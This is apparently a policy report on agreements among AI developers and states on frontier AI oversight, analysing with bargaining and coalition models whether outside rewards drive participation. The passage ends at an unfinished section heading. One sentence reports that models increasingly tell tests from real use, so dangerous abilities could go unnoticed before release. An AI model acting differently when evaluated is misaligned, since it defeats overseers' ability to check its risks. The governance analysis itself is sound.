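# Agreements among AI developers and states on frontier AI oversight, and whether outside incentives bring them about

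## What these agreements are and what counts as an outside incentive

Since 2023, governments and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have signed a series of agreements on how to test, monitor and audit the most capable systems. Most are public pledges, one is a treaty, and few carry any penalty for ignoring them. The parties' reasons for signing are less clear. A company or state may join because it wants the safety that an agreement would bring, and it may also join because a powerful government can reward or punish it. The difference matters to anyone who wants wider or stricter agreements, because if rewards brought in the present signatories, more rewards might bring in others, and if they played no part, the money and effort spent on them would do more good elsewhere.

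### The parties and what oversight consists of

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and producing images. Few companies train frontier models. Sixteen companies signed the first large pledge, which the White House secured in 2023, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that some of them largely do not develop models.

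The governments fall into two groups. A developer's home government can pass laws that bind the company, buy its products and control its exports. Most frontier companies are based in the United States, and most of the rest are in China. Most other states have no frontier developer of their own, but they have customers, and the European Union (EU) has a market so large that few developers would want to lose it.

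*Oversight* means testing, monitoring, auditing or reporting that lets someone other than the team building a model check its risks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals for international agreements that researchers had published since 2023, in which the same components keep coming up. Evaluations test what a model can do, especially whether it could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Security audits check whether an intruder could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Governance audits examine the company itself, including its risk assessments, emergency procedures and staff attitudes to safety. Regulators can also monitor *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. They can count chips because these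 are physical goods that come from a few suppliers. Most of the proposals use the amount of computation in a training run to decide which models need checking. The EU's AI Act sets such a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic.

How much a check reveals depends on the tester's access. With black-box access, an outside tester can only question the model and read its answers, as a customer would. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the model's weights and internal workings. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.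 A party that agrees to testing therefore commits to a procedure that may miss such problems.

### Four forms of agreement

The loosest form of agreement is the public pledge, in which companies state what they will do but are not legally bound to do it. A recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it covers internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, and is not legally enforceable. The accord's name can mislead, because people in the industry usually reserve "super intelligence" for AI that surpasses human ability. On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial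 intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in official usage, as IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, so the official American term now covers AI of any level.

Signing a code of practice backed by law is also voluntary, but the underlying legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. For example, a developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gets a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, while one that declines must show this by other means.

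Two states can also make an arrangement without a treaty. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Such an arrangement lasts as long as both governments want it to.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and enters into force a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). No other signatory had done so as of September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article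 *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026; roughly, "easy to sign, harder to keep"). Because the EU is not a Council member state, the convention still needed four ratifications, at least three of them from members. It is also a weak instrument for frontier AI. Private companies build most frontier models, and Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect.

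The main agreements from 2023 to December 2026 are as follows.

| Date | Agreement | Parties | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, with additions in September 2023 and July 2024 | White House Voluntary Commitments | US government; seven companies, then eight more, then Apple | Voluntary, no penalties |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments, for developers to adopt | Voluntary |
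| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the first AI Safety Summit | Political declaration |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Developers, at the AI Seoul Summit | Voluntary |
| August 2024 | Testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | The institute; OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | EU, US, UK and others; Canada and Japan from 2025 | Binding on ratifiers once in force; not in force in September 2026 |
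| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission; developers that choose to sign | Voluntary signature, binding law underneath |
| September 2026 | AI safety channel | US and China | Political arrangement |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | President Trump; Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Voluntary, not enforceable |
| November 2026 | Understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions | US and China | Political understanding, on the US account |
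| 3 December 2026 | Implementation dates for the Accord | US officials; the Accord's signatory companies | Voluntary targets |

### Why a party might join

One reason to join is the benefit of the agreement itself. A developer that worries about a serious accident gains if its rivals test their models too, and its own caution puts it at less of a disadvantage if competitors are equally cautious. A reason not to join is the *adoption cost*, which is whatever a party loses in money, power or competitive position by meeting the conditions. A party may also be tempted by *free-riding*, which means benefiting from others' restraint without accepting the same limits.

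In this report, a *sponsor* is a powerful government or body that promotes an agreement and can reward joining or penalise staying out. An *external incentive* is the reward or penalty that the sponsor attaches, as distinct from the benefit of the agreement itself. *Conditionality* means that the sponsor gives a reward only after the recipient has met stated conditions. A sponsor has *leverage* to the extent that it can change another party's decision by granting or withholding something that party needs. A party's *outside option* is the best it can get without joining, including a rival sponsor's offer. The sponsor's leverage shrinks as that option improves.

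Trade restrictions are a clear example of an outside incentive. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an international body that would certify states' compliance with AI standards and require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Even a state that cared nothing for AI safety would have a reason to seek certification. Other inducements are harder to classify. Several proposals include a joint international laboratory, and access to it might attract members, but that access could be seen as either a benefit of the agreement or a sponsor's reward. A reasonable test is whether somebody could deny a state access to the laboratory without changing the safety rules. If so, access is an outside incentive, even though it appears in the same treaty.

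Parties may also join for reasons that have little to do with either safety or a sponsor's offer, such as reputation. Portfolio, drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, points out that a government that signs the Council of Europe's convention can present itself as a supporter of AI rules based on human rights well before it has to change anything at home. A company might sign a pledge to make legislation look unnecessary, or favour rules whose fixed costs, such as an outside auditor's fees, weigh more on smaller rivals. It might also sign because its competitors have. Eight companies joined the White House commitments two months after the first seven, which is consistent with imitation but equally consistent with the White House approaching companies in turn.

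A company that signs to fend off legislation is responding to an external incentive if officials have threatened to legislate unless it signs, but not if it merely guesses, without any offer or threat, that a pledge will calm legislators. The evidence on whether companies signed the 2026 Accord to fend off legislation is mixed. According to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, Trump stressed that the industry would police itself, which suits a company hoping to avoid rules. But the same article reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman pushed for government guardrails, and the Accord itself says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. For those two companies, at least, a wish to shape legislation seems a better explanation than a wish to avoid it altogether.

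### Signing and doing

*Participation* means signing or joining an agreement, and *compliance* means doing what it requires. An incentive can bring about participation without compliance, most obviously when the sponsor gives the reward at signing. According to Wang and colleagues, a voluntary measure can fall short when a company stays out, says it takes part but implements nothing, implements only some of the measure, or acts in ways that no outsider can verify. In the last case, the company may have kept its promise but published no evidence of it.

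States join a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Signing signals support and, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state takes on the treaty's full obligations only when it ratifies. States can keep signing a treaty that hardly any of them ratify. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists Armenia as signing in January 2026 and Albania in June. A study of that convention would find fairly broad participation if it counted signatures, but almost none if it counted ratifications.

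The parties to a pledge may sign before anyone has settled what compliance involves. The Accord's signatories agreed its first deadlines with US officials on 3 December 2026, more than two months after the ceremony, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. Because the companies could only guess at the adoption cost when they signed, their signatures are weaker evidence of how much they were prepared to give up and how large a reward they would have needed.

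### What would show that an incentive mattered

An incentive drove a party's participation if the party would have stayed out without it. Nobody can directly observe what the party would have done, but three kinds of evidence bear on it.

The first test is whether the sponsor offered the reward before the party decided. A reward that nobody had mentioned or expected at the time of signing cannot have caused the signature. The test is better at ruling out a reward as the cause than at confirming it, because a party may have made up its mind long before the offer arrived, even if it signed afterwards. It can also wrongly rule out an incentive if a company signs in the unspoken hope of later favours.

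A stronger test compares parties to see whether those offered more by the sponsor joined more often. If companies with large government contracts at stake sign and otherwise similar companies without them do not, the contracts become a plausible cause. But sponsors choose where to make their offers. Rewards will look more effective than they are if the sponsor offers them mainly to parties already inclined to join, and less effective if it offers them mainly to reluctant ones.

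The remaining test is whether parties withdraw once the reward is gone. This is hard to apply to a pledge, since a company can stop doing what it promised and remain a signatory without consequence. Something close to this test took place in the United States, where the Biden administration secured the 2023 commitments and then issued an executive order on AI. The order was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues observe that nobody undid the commitments. This does not show that the companies never needed encouragement, because they lost nothing by staying on the list, and it is not clear that the order had been rewarding them for being there. When neither leaving nor staying has consequences, changes in conduct are better evidence. Wang and colleagues therefore want companies to report what they changed because of a commitment, as distinct from what they would have done anyway.

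All three tests need more cases than AI governance has so far produced. In an invented example, ten companies attend a meeting, and a sponsor has promised something to five of them. Six companies sign, four with a promise and two without. Companies with a promise signed at twice the rate of the others. But if the promises had no effect and the signatures fell at random, four or more of the five companies with a promise would still sign about 26% of the time (in 55 of the 210 ways to pick six signatories from ten companies). Real companies also watch one another, so their ten decisions would carry less information than ten independent ones.

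Comparing those who received offers with those who did not requires knowing who was offered what. The Accord followed a private luncheon at the White House. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were among the guests who did not sign, but the guest list does not show whether anyone asked them to, or what the six signatories were told beforehand.

The problem is worse between states, because leaders bargain over many things at once. By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their earlier meetings that year had produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, a framework for cutting tariffs and an extension of their trade truce, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Either side might have accepted the AI item in exchange for something on trade, or both might have wanted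 it for its own sake. The content of a private understanding can also be uncertain. After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which carries both accounts.

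## Bargaining theory on when a conditional reward wins a signature

A sponsor can offer a large reward and still fail to win a signature. The other party may doubt that the reward will arrive, expect to receive it whether or not it joins, or have a better offer elsewhere. The *external incentives model*, a bargaining theory, combines these considerations. Two political scientists, Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier, developed it to explain why governments in Central and Eastern Europe adopted EU rules before their countries became members. Their paper *Governance by conditionality* (2004) concluded that the model explained this better than the alternatives. They restated the model in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2017) and reviewed how well it had held up in other settings.

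### Unequal dependence

The model has a sponsor, the EU in the original work, and a target, the government the sponsor hopes to influence. Each side compares the possible deals and rejects any that would leave it worse off. Whichever side needs an agreement less, or has the better alternative if talks fail, has more bargaining power. The EU and the Western Balkans are an extreme case of unequal bargaining power. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that in 2016 the EU accounted for almost 75% of the region's trade, while the region supplied around 1% of EU imports.

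The sponsor chooses both the reward and the conditions. The target can refuse, in which case the sponsor normally keeps the reward and adds no further punishment. The model takes the sponsor's choices as given, so it cannot explain why a sponsor asks for one thing rather than another. It also assumes that the target must change its laws or practices, and bear the burden of doing so, before it finds out whether the sponsor will deliver the reward.

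### Four conditions for an effective offer

The first considerations are the size of the reward and how soon it arrives. A larger reward should move a government more than a smaller one, and money, market access or voting power should move it more than public praise. A reward that is years away has less effect, especially on a government that must bear the burdens of the agreement now.

The conditions also need to be clear. If a government does not know exactly what it has to do, it may delay, do too little or take the wrong measures. A sponsor can reduce this risk by stating its conditions precisely and giving regular feedback. It can also identify which conditions are indispensable, because a government with a long list of demands will work on those it cannot avoid. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard clarity as generally secondary and put much more weight on credibility.

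For a conditional reward to be credible, the target must believe both the promise that the sponsor will deliver the reward if the target meets the conditions and the threat that the sponsor will withhold it otherwise. The target sees no reason to comply if it expects the sponsor to withhold the reward regardless or to deliver it regardless.

Adoption costs are the remaining condition. They are highest when compliance would endanger the government's hold on power, for example by causing it to lose an election or a coalition partner. Political scientists call groups that can block a change *veto players*. They might include a court, a party in the governing coalition or a well-organised industry, and adoption costs rise with the number of them that stand to lose. A government may also be willing to comply but lack the money or expertise.

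The original model assumed that meeting the conditions always had drawbacks for the government, because it would otherwise have adopted the rules already. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier later allowed for an exception. A government may want a reform that its opponents at home have blocked, and use the sponsor's offer to overcome them. In that case the reward influences the opponents, so a researcher who looked only at what the government wanted would wrongly conclude that the offer had made no difference.

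### Why power strengthens the threat and weakens the promise

On this model, a sponsor's power makes its threat more credible but its promise less credible. A powerful sponsor gains little from having the target as a member and can easily leave it out, so the target has good reason to believe the threat. For the same reason, the sponsor has little to gain from delivering the reward after the target complies. Once a small country has rewritten its laws to suit a larger one, for example, it has no obvious way to make the larger one open its market.

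As negotiations go on, the sponsor spends money and effort on preparing the target, which it would waste by walking away. The target therefore has more reason to trust the sponsor's promise and less reason to fear its threat. The sponsor's leverage falls further once it has delivered the reward. BiEPAG's *How Accession Treaties Can Strengthen Europe* (2026) describes EU conditionality as strongest before a country joins and fading afterwards.

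A sponsor can strengthen both parts of its credibility by rewarding every party that complies and no party that does not. This is harder for a sponsor made up of many governments or institutions. The political scientists Freyburg and Richter argue that target governments listen to individual EU member states as well as to the EU's formal offer. If one member announces that it will never accept a candidate, the EU's promise becomes less credible, whatever its official position. A sponsor can also weaken its promise by changing what the reward is worth. Members' access to EU funds now depends on rule-of-law standards, and The Loop's *Enlargement and the rise of endless conditionality* observes that candidates can therefore no longer be sure of receiving the full benefits of joining.

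A rival sponsor weakens both the first sponsor's threat to withhold a reward and its promise to deliver one. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier use the term *cross-conditionality* for a comparable reward that another power offers on easier terms. The threat weakens because the target has an alternative, and because a sponsor that fears losing the target may grant the reward without insisting on its conditions. The promise becomes less attractive because the target can compare it with the rival's offer. However, competition also gives the first sponsor a stronger reason to keep its word, so a target might find the promise easier to believe and still prefer the rival's offer.

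### A worked example

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier state their model in words. The following formula is this report's own simplification of it. A target complies if

p·d<sup>t</sup>·R − C > the larger of A and s·d<sup>t</sup>·R

where:

- R is what the reward is worth to the target;
- d is the yearly discount factor, so that with d = 0.9 a reward loses a tenth of its value for each year of waiting;
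- t is the delay in years;
- p is the chance that the sponsor pays a target that complies;
- s is the chance that the sponsor pays a target that does not comply;
- C is the adoption cost, which the target bears at once;
- A is the value of a rival's offer, after subtracting whatever the rival asks in return.

The left side is what the target can expect from complying. The right side is the best it can do otherwise, either by taking the rival's offer or by doing nothing and hoping the sponsor gives the reward anyway. A credible promise means a high p, and a credible threat means a low s. Vague conditions lower p, because a target that misunderstands them may do the work and still not meet them.

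Suppose R = 100, d = 0.9, t = 2, p = 0.8, s = 0.1, C = 40 and A = 0. After two years of discounting, the reward is worth 81. A target that complies can expect 0.8 × 81 − 40 = 24.8, and one that does not can expect 0.1 × 81 = 8.1, so the target complies. The table changes these numbers one at a time.

| Change from the starting values | Complying | Best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 8.1 | Complies |
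| s rises to 0.5 | 24.8 | 40.5 | Refuses |
| A rises to 30 | 24.8 | 30 | Refuses |
| p falls to 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.1 | Refuses |
| t rises to 6 years | 2.5 | 5.3 | Refuses |

When s rises to 0.5, the value of complying does not change, and the sponsor's reward still far exceeds the adoption cost. The target refuses because it has a good chance of getting the reward without complying.

If there is no rival offer, the formula reduces to (p − s)·d<sup>t</sup>·R > C. The two chances affect the result only through their difference, so a sponsor loses as much by becoming ten points more likely to pay refusers as by becoming ten points less likely to pay compliers. With s at 0.1, any reward above about 71 secures compliance, but with s at 0.5, the sponsor must offer about 165. If it pays everyone regardless, no reward is large enough. *A model of Europeanisation with and without convergence* reaches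 a parallel result for punishments, finding that the EU's tolerance of breaches matters as much as the severity of its penalties.

The formula also helps reconcile two claims about timing. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expect a reward to work better as its date approaches. Steunenberg and Dimitrova (2007), in *Compliance in the EU enlargement process*, treat accession as a bargaining game and find that conditionality loses much of its effect once the EU has set the date. These claims can both be right, because a fixed date may change s as well as t. If the reward in the example is one year away instead of two, complying is worth 32 and refusing only 9. But if announcing the date also convinces the target that it will get in regardless, so s rises to 0.5, refusing is worth 45 and the target stops making an effort. Steunenberg and Dimitrova find that the EU has tried to prevent this by dividing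 the process into stages, each with its own conditions, which also keeps candidates uncertain about the final date.

Whether a reward wins a signature on an AI agreement depends a good deal on what the sponsor checks before it pays. C is the cost of whatever the target must do to get the reward. If the sponsor pays at signing, C is only the cost of signing, which may be close to zero for a voluntary pledge. A modest reward will then win the signature, though not necessarily compliance. If the sponsor waits for an auditor's report, C includes the cost of passing the audit, and the same reward may not win even the signature.

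The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured p or s for any AI agreement. This points to a weakness in both the formula and the model, because when a state turns down an offer, a researcher can always say afterwards that its adoption costs must have been high or that it must have doubted the promise. In the journal version of their 2017 paper, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2019) acknowledge that the model's conditions are very abstract and that researchers must specify them for each context before testing them properly. They add that the model assumes generally favourable background conditions without spelling them out. To apply the model to AI agreements, a researcher would have to estimate the adoption costs and the offer's credibility from evidence other than the state's decision.

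### Persuasion and copying

The model does not easily explain why a party would accept costly rules when nobody has offered it anything, or keep to them after it has received its reward. Two rival accounts address these cases.

In *social learning*, a party adopts a rule because others have persuaded it that the rule is right. Checkel's *Why Comply?* (2001) distinguishes this from the simpler learning that bargaining theories already allow, in which a party gains new information but wants the same things as before. For example, a developer might discover that its model can help with cyberattacks and test more carefully to avoid a lawsuit. Social learning changes what a party wants. The developer's managers might come to see outside testing as part of doing the job properly, and would then want it even without the risk of a lawsuit.

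Drawing on research in social psychology, Checkel suggests that persuasion is more likely to succeed when:

- the listener faces a new and uncertain situation, such as a crisis or a failed policy;
- the listener has few settled beliefs that conflict with the message;
- the speaker is a respected member of a group to which the listener belongs or wants to belong;
- the speaker argues seriously and does not lecture or make demands;
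- the conversation takes place in private, away from political pressure.

None of these conditions concerns the size of the reward, so social learning makes predictions that the external incentives model does not. It predicts, for example, that newcomers to a subject will be easier to win over than experienced officials with as much to gain, that a party will keep complying after the reward stops, and that a sponsor who makes demands may do worse than one who argues, even if both offer the same reward.

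It is difficult to tell a party that has changed its mind from one that merely says so. Checkel interviewed 85 people involved in European debates on citizenship and minority rights, some of them twice. He asked many of them to rank four descriptions of their dealings with others (coercion, bargaining, imitation and persuasion), and checked their answers against press coverage and confidential documents. Someone who only pretends to agree is likely to give different reasons to different audiences, whereas someone who has copied others will have few reasons to give. This approach needs access to private discussions, which AI companies and governments rarely allow. A sponsor would also use a closed meeting to make an offer that it did not want to publicise. The private luncheon that preceded the 2026 Accord is therefore equally consistent with persuasion and bargaining.

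The other account is *lesson-drawing*, in which a government unhappy with how things work at home adopts a model from elsewhere to solve its own problem. The source of the rule need not do anything, or even know about it. *Europeanization beyond Europe* (Schimmelfennig, 2012) gives the example of the Andean Pact. Its founders wanted to correct the failures of an earlier Latin American trade association and borrowed the European Community's institutions, including a court, although the EU had not directly encouraged them. Lesson-drawing predicts that adoption will follow a failure at home rather than an offer from abroad. It also predicts that a government will adopt only the parts of the rules that suit it, while a conditional reward can secure even the parts it dislikes.

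Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier later said they had been somewhat careless in treating lesson-drawing as one thing, because a government may copy a rule either for its results or because having it seems proper. If the rule fails, a government that copied it for results should drop it, but one that copied it for respectability might keep it on paper.

Each of the three accounts can be right about different cases. In the EU's eastern enlargement, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that social learning and lesson-drawing mattered mostly where there was no conditional offer of membership. But after joining, the new members followed single market rules better than they had expected from the external incentives model, which they call puzzling. A party may join for the reward and stay for other reasons, so evidence about why it stays cannot establish why it joined.

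### Offers to companies

The model deals with governments, but a sponsor can also make conditional offers to companies. Schimmelfennig distinguishes offers meant to get a company to follow the rules itself from offers meant to get it to press its own government to adopt them.

A company can value some rewards, such as a government contract, more easily than a government can value membership of an organisation. Goodwill in future dealings with officials is much harder to value. Unclear conditions cause the same problem for companies as for governments, but the signatories of the 2026 Accord may have accepted them because they expected to help settle the details.

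The threat changes more, because a foreign sponsor usually just withholds its reward, whereas a home government can also regulate a company that refuses. This may leave the company worse off than if nobody had made it an offer. In the example above, the target refused when s was 0.5, because refusing was worth 40.5. If refusal also brought an expected penalty of 20, it would be worth only 20.5, and the target would comply for 24.8. The promise may be weaker than one between states, since it often depends on officials who could lose office at the next election. A government will also find it hard to shut out a company whose models its agencies rely on, which gives the company some bargaining power.

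A company's directors, investors or most valuable researchers may be able to block a commitment, even though it has no voters to lose. The procedures attached to a reward can also be a burden. NEIS Center's *Industrial Policy Conditionality*, which draws on research into EU support for strategic industries, notes that conditions take up firms' time, administrative capacity and attention, influence which firms take part and lead to workarounds. Because this burden is heavier for small firms, a sponsor that sets demanding procedures may attract mainly large ones, whatever their attitude to safety. The model also has only one target, so it leaves out how rivals' decisions affect a company's costs.

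Companies also adopt rules when no sponsor has made them an offer. Schimmelfennig points out that a firm that wants to take part in the EU's market has to follow the EU's rules, and that this pull grows with the size of the market and the strength of its regulators. Where enforcement is reliable, the credibility problem largely disappears, because only firms that follow the rules can sell there. In the formula, p is close to 1 and s is close to 0. This gives a firm a reason to obey the law, but it has a reason to sign a voluntary code only if signing brings something extra, such as a cheaper way to show that it complies.

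## Coalition models and the treaty designs built on them

The external incentives model covers one target at a time, so it does not show how free-riding limits the number of parties that join an agreement. Economists have modelled this problem since the early 1990s, mainly to explain pollution treaties. They can use these models to calculate how large a reward or penalty would persuade one more party to join.

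### Why agreements stay small

No court or police force can make a state join a treaty, and a state that has joined can withdraw after giving notice. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, concludes that an agreement to protect something like the ozone layer therefore has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

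*International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) describes the standard two-stage model. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then act as a single player, doing what is best for the group, while every other country does what is best for itself.

Suppose 20 parties, either states or developers, can each exercise restraint, for example by holding back a new model until outsiders have tested it. A party that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives every party, itself included, a benefit of 1. A party acting alone would lose 3.5 to gain 1, so it does not restrain itself. If all 20 do, each ends up with 20 − 3.5 = 16.5.

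Three signatories would not hold back either, because each act of restraint loses them 3.5 and gains them only 3 in total. Four signatories would hold back, because each act gains them 4.

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | A signatory that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 20 | 16.5 | – | 19 |

The stable group size is four. A member that leaves a group of four loses its payoff of 0.5, because the other three stop holding back. An outsider that joins the four sees its payoff fall from 4 to 1.5, so it stays out. In any larger group, a member can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Kolstad 2011) gives the general rule for this simple version of the model. The stable size is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit it brings to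 one party, rounded up to a whole number. Here the ratio is 3.5, which rounds up to four.

Under this rule, agreements tend to be smallest where cooperation would achieve the most. Barrett found the same result in a more general model in 1994. In the next table, the benefit stays at 1 and the cost varies.

| Cost of restraint | Each party's gain if all 20 hold back | Stable size | Share of the possible total gain achieved |
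|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18.5 | 2 | 10% |
| 3.5 | 16.5 | 4 | 20% |
| 10.5 | 9.5 | 11 | 55% |

When the cost of restraint is low but above 1, two parties are enough to make it worthwhile. Those two will hold back whatever the others do, so the other 18 have no reason to join. Below a cost of 1, this problem disappears because each party would hold back for its own sake. On this model, outside incentives are most needed for safety measures that cost a developer somewhat more than it gains from them itself, but much less than everyone gains together.

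The result depends on what a party expects to happen after it leaves. If the agreement collapsed whenever anyone left, all 20 parties would stay, since a party that left would get nothing instead of 16.5. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest that negotiators could write such a rule into a treaty, and cite the Maastricht treaty as an example. But the remaining 19 would each get 15.5 if they kept the agreement going, so a party thinking of leaving has good reason to doubt that they would end it.

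The standard model allows only one agreement. Carraro and Siniscalco report that when countries can form several, several usually emerge, and never a single one that includes everybody. In the example, five separate agreements of four parties each would lead all 20 to hold back. A party that left its group would get 16 instead of 16.5, because its three partners would stop holding back. That is only 0.5 less, and a single departure would end the restraint of all four parties. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that one global agreement on AI must do better than several smaller ones.

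### Large treaties and laboratory evidence

Real environmental agreements are larger than the model predicts. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that they have 25 members on average and that more than three quarters have more than five.

One explanation is that treaties with many members require little of them. Barrett describes *consensus treaties*, which every affected country joins because the obligations are light enough for a mild threat to enforce. Countries then free-ride by all doing too little. Compliance may be high for the same reason, since countries may sign only what they would have done anyway. Many signatories and perfect compliance would therefore not show that an AI agreement had changed much. Barrett still sees value in such treaties, because many countries doing a little can achieve more than a few doing a lot, especially when the total cost falls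 as more take part.

Harstad has a more hopeful explanation. In his model, a treaty limits emissions but lets each country decide how much to invest in green technology. Countries invest little when a new round of negotiations is close, because the country with the best technology will have to make the deepest cuts. If one country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. Investment then falls, which hurts the absent country along with everyone else. This threat can hold a large coalition together because it is credible: the members prefer to wait. When the treaty also fixes investment, the threat disappears and few countries join. An AI agreement with the same structure would specify tests but let each party decide how much to spend on safety research. Whether safety research would respond to the length of an agreement in the same way is unclear.

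*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) shows that large coalitions are also possible when signatories cooperate only partially. In its model, membership can grow over time.

Laboratory experiments give mixed support to the theory. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm had players decide whether to join a group that would contribute to a shared benefit. As the standard model predicts, few joined when members had to contribute the amount that was best for the group. But groups that asked for less did not attract more members, which counts against the idea that lighter obligations bring in reluctant players. The most successful rule let each member propose a minimum contribution and bound all members to the lowest proposal. The way members set the terms seems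 to matter, as well as how demanding the terms are.

People in experiments also cooperate more than purely selfish players would. Kolstad cites an experiment in which two players each received 2 if neither cooperated. If only one cooperated, that player got 1 and the other got 7. Selfish players would never cooperate in this game, but the cooperation rate was 15% when mutual cooperation paid 4 each, 45% when it paid 5 and 70% when it paid 6. Cooperation tends to fall when people repeat such games and to rise when they can talk to each other.

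Kolstad finds, however, that parties who care about others contribute more on their own but form smaller stable coalitions, because a smaller group now finds it worthwhile to act. He also finds that parties of similar wealth form more stable coalitions, unless members can pay each other. These results are only suggestive for AI, because governments and companies answer to voters or shareholders and have far more at stake than players in a laboratory experiment.

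### What it takes to add a fifth party

In the example, a fifth party that joins gets 1.5 instead of 4. It needs a payment for joining, a penalty for staying out, or a mix of the two, worth at least 2.5 in total. This total does not fall as the agreement grows, because a party always loses 3.5 and gains 1 from restraint.

The four members can afford the payment of 2.5, because the newcomer's restraint is worth 1 to each of them, or 4 in total. If they split the payment equally, each pays 0.625 and ends up with 0.875 instead of 0.5. They could even pay all 16 outsiders. Each member would then pay 10 and end up with 6.5, but each outsider would end up with 19.

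But each payment makes the payers less necessary to the agreement. In a group of four, any member's departure ends the agreement. In a group of five, a member can leave, stop paying and rely on the other four to continue, for a payoff of 4 instead of 0.875. Carraro and Siniscalco conclude that payments enlarge an agreement only if the paying countries have committed themselves to cooperating, which means the agreement is no longer fully self-enforcing. Their earlier paper, *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993), finds that with such a commitment, payments can even bring in every country. Barrett is more pessimistic, holding that payments by themselves change almost nothing when members can rely only on threats they would actually carry out.

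An outside sponsor with its own money could take over the members' role. If it paid slightly more than 2.5 to every party that held back, all 20 would do so. This would cost the sponsor a little over 50 and produce a total gain of 330. It would have to pay the original four too, or they would do better to leave and return as paid newcomers. The sponsor has to be as committed as the members would have been, because if the parties expect it to lose interest, the outcome will be the same as without a sponsor.

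A penalty can be less burdensome, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. But once an outsider has refused, punishing it usually hurts the members too. Barrett points out that larger temptations need larger penalties, and members are less likely to impose a penalty the more it hurts them. Members also cannot threaten to give up their own restraint, since doing so would harm them.

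Penalties affect the decision to join in another way: they can turn it into what game theorists call a *coordination game*, in which each party wants to do what most of the others do. Suppose that each member can impose a loss of 0.25 on every outsider without losing anything itself, perhaps by closing its market. An outsider then loses 1.5 if there are six members and 3 if there are twelve. An agreement that starts with six members shrinks to four, because the penalty is below 2.5, while one that starts with twelve grows to include all 20. A sponsor might then need to pay only the first dozen or so, and only until the rest had joined. A single member with a very large market could have the same effect as many members with small ones.

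A coalition can also attract members by offering a benefit that outsiders cannot share. Carraro and Siniscalco call this *issue linkage* and give the example of joint research whose results stay mostly within the group. For AI, the shared laboratory in several proposals could provide such a benefit. But its value may decline as more members join, because a technical lead is worth less when more competitors have it. Carraro and Siniscalco show that existing members may then turn away countries that want to join, so the laboratory's founders might exclude states that it would otherwise draw into a safety agreement.

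### The Montreal Protocol and climate clubs

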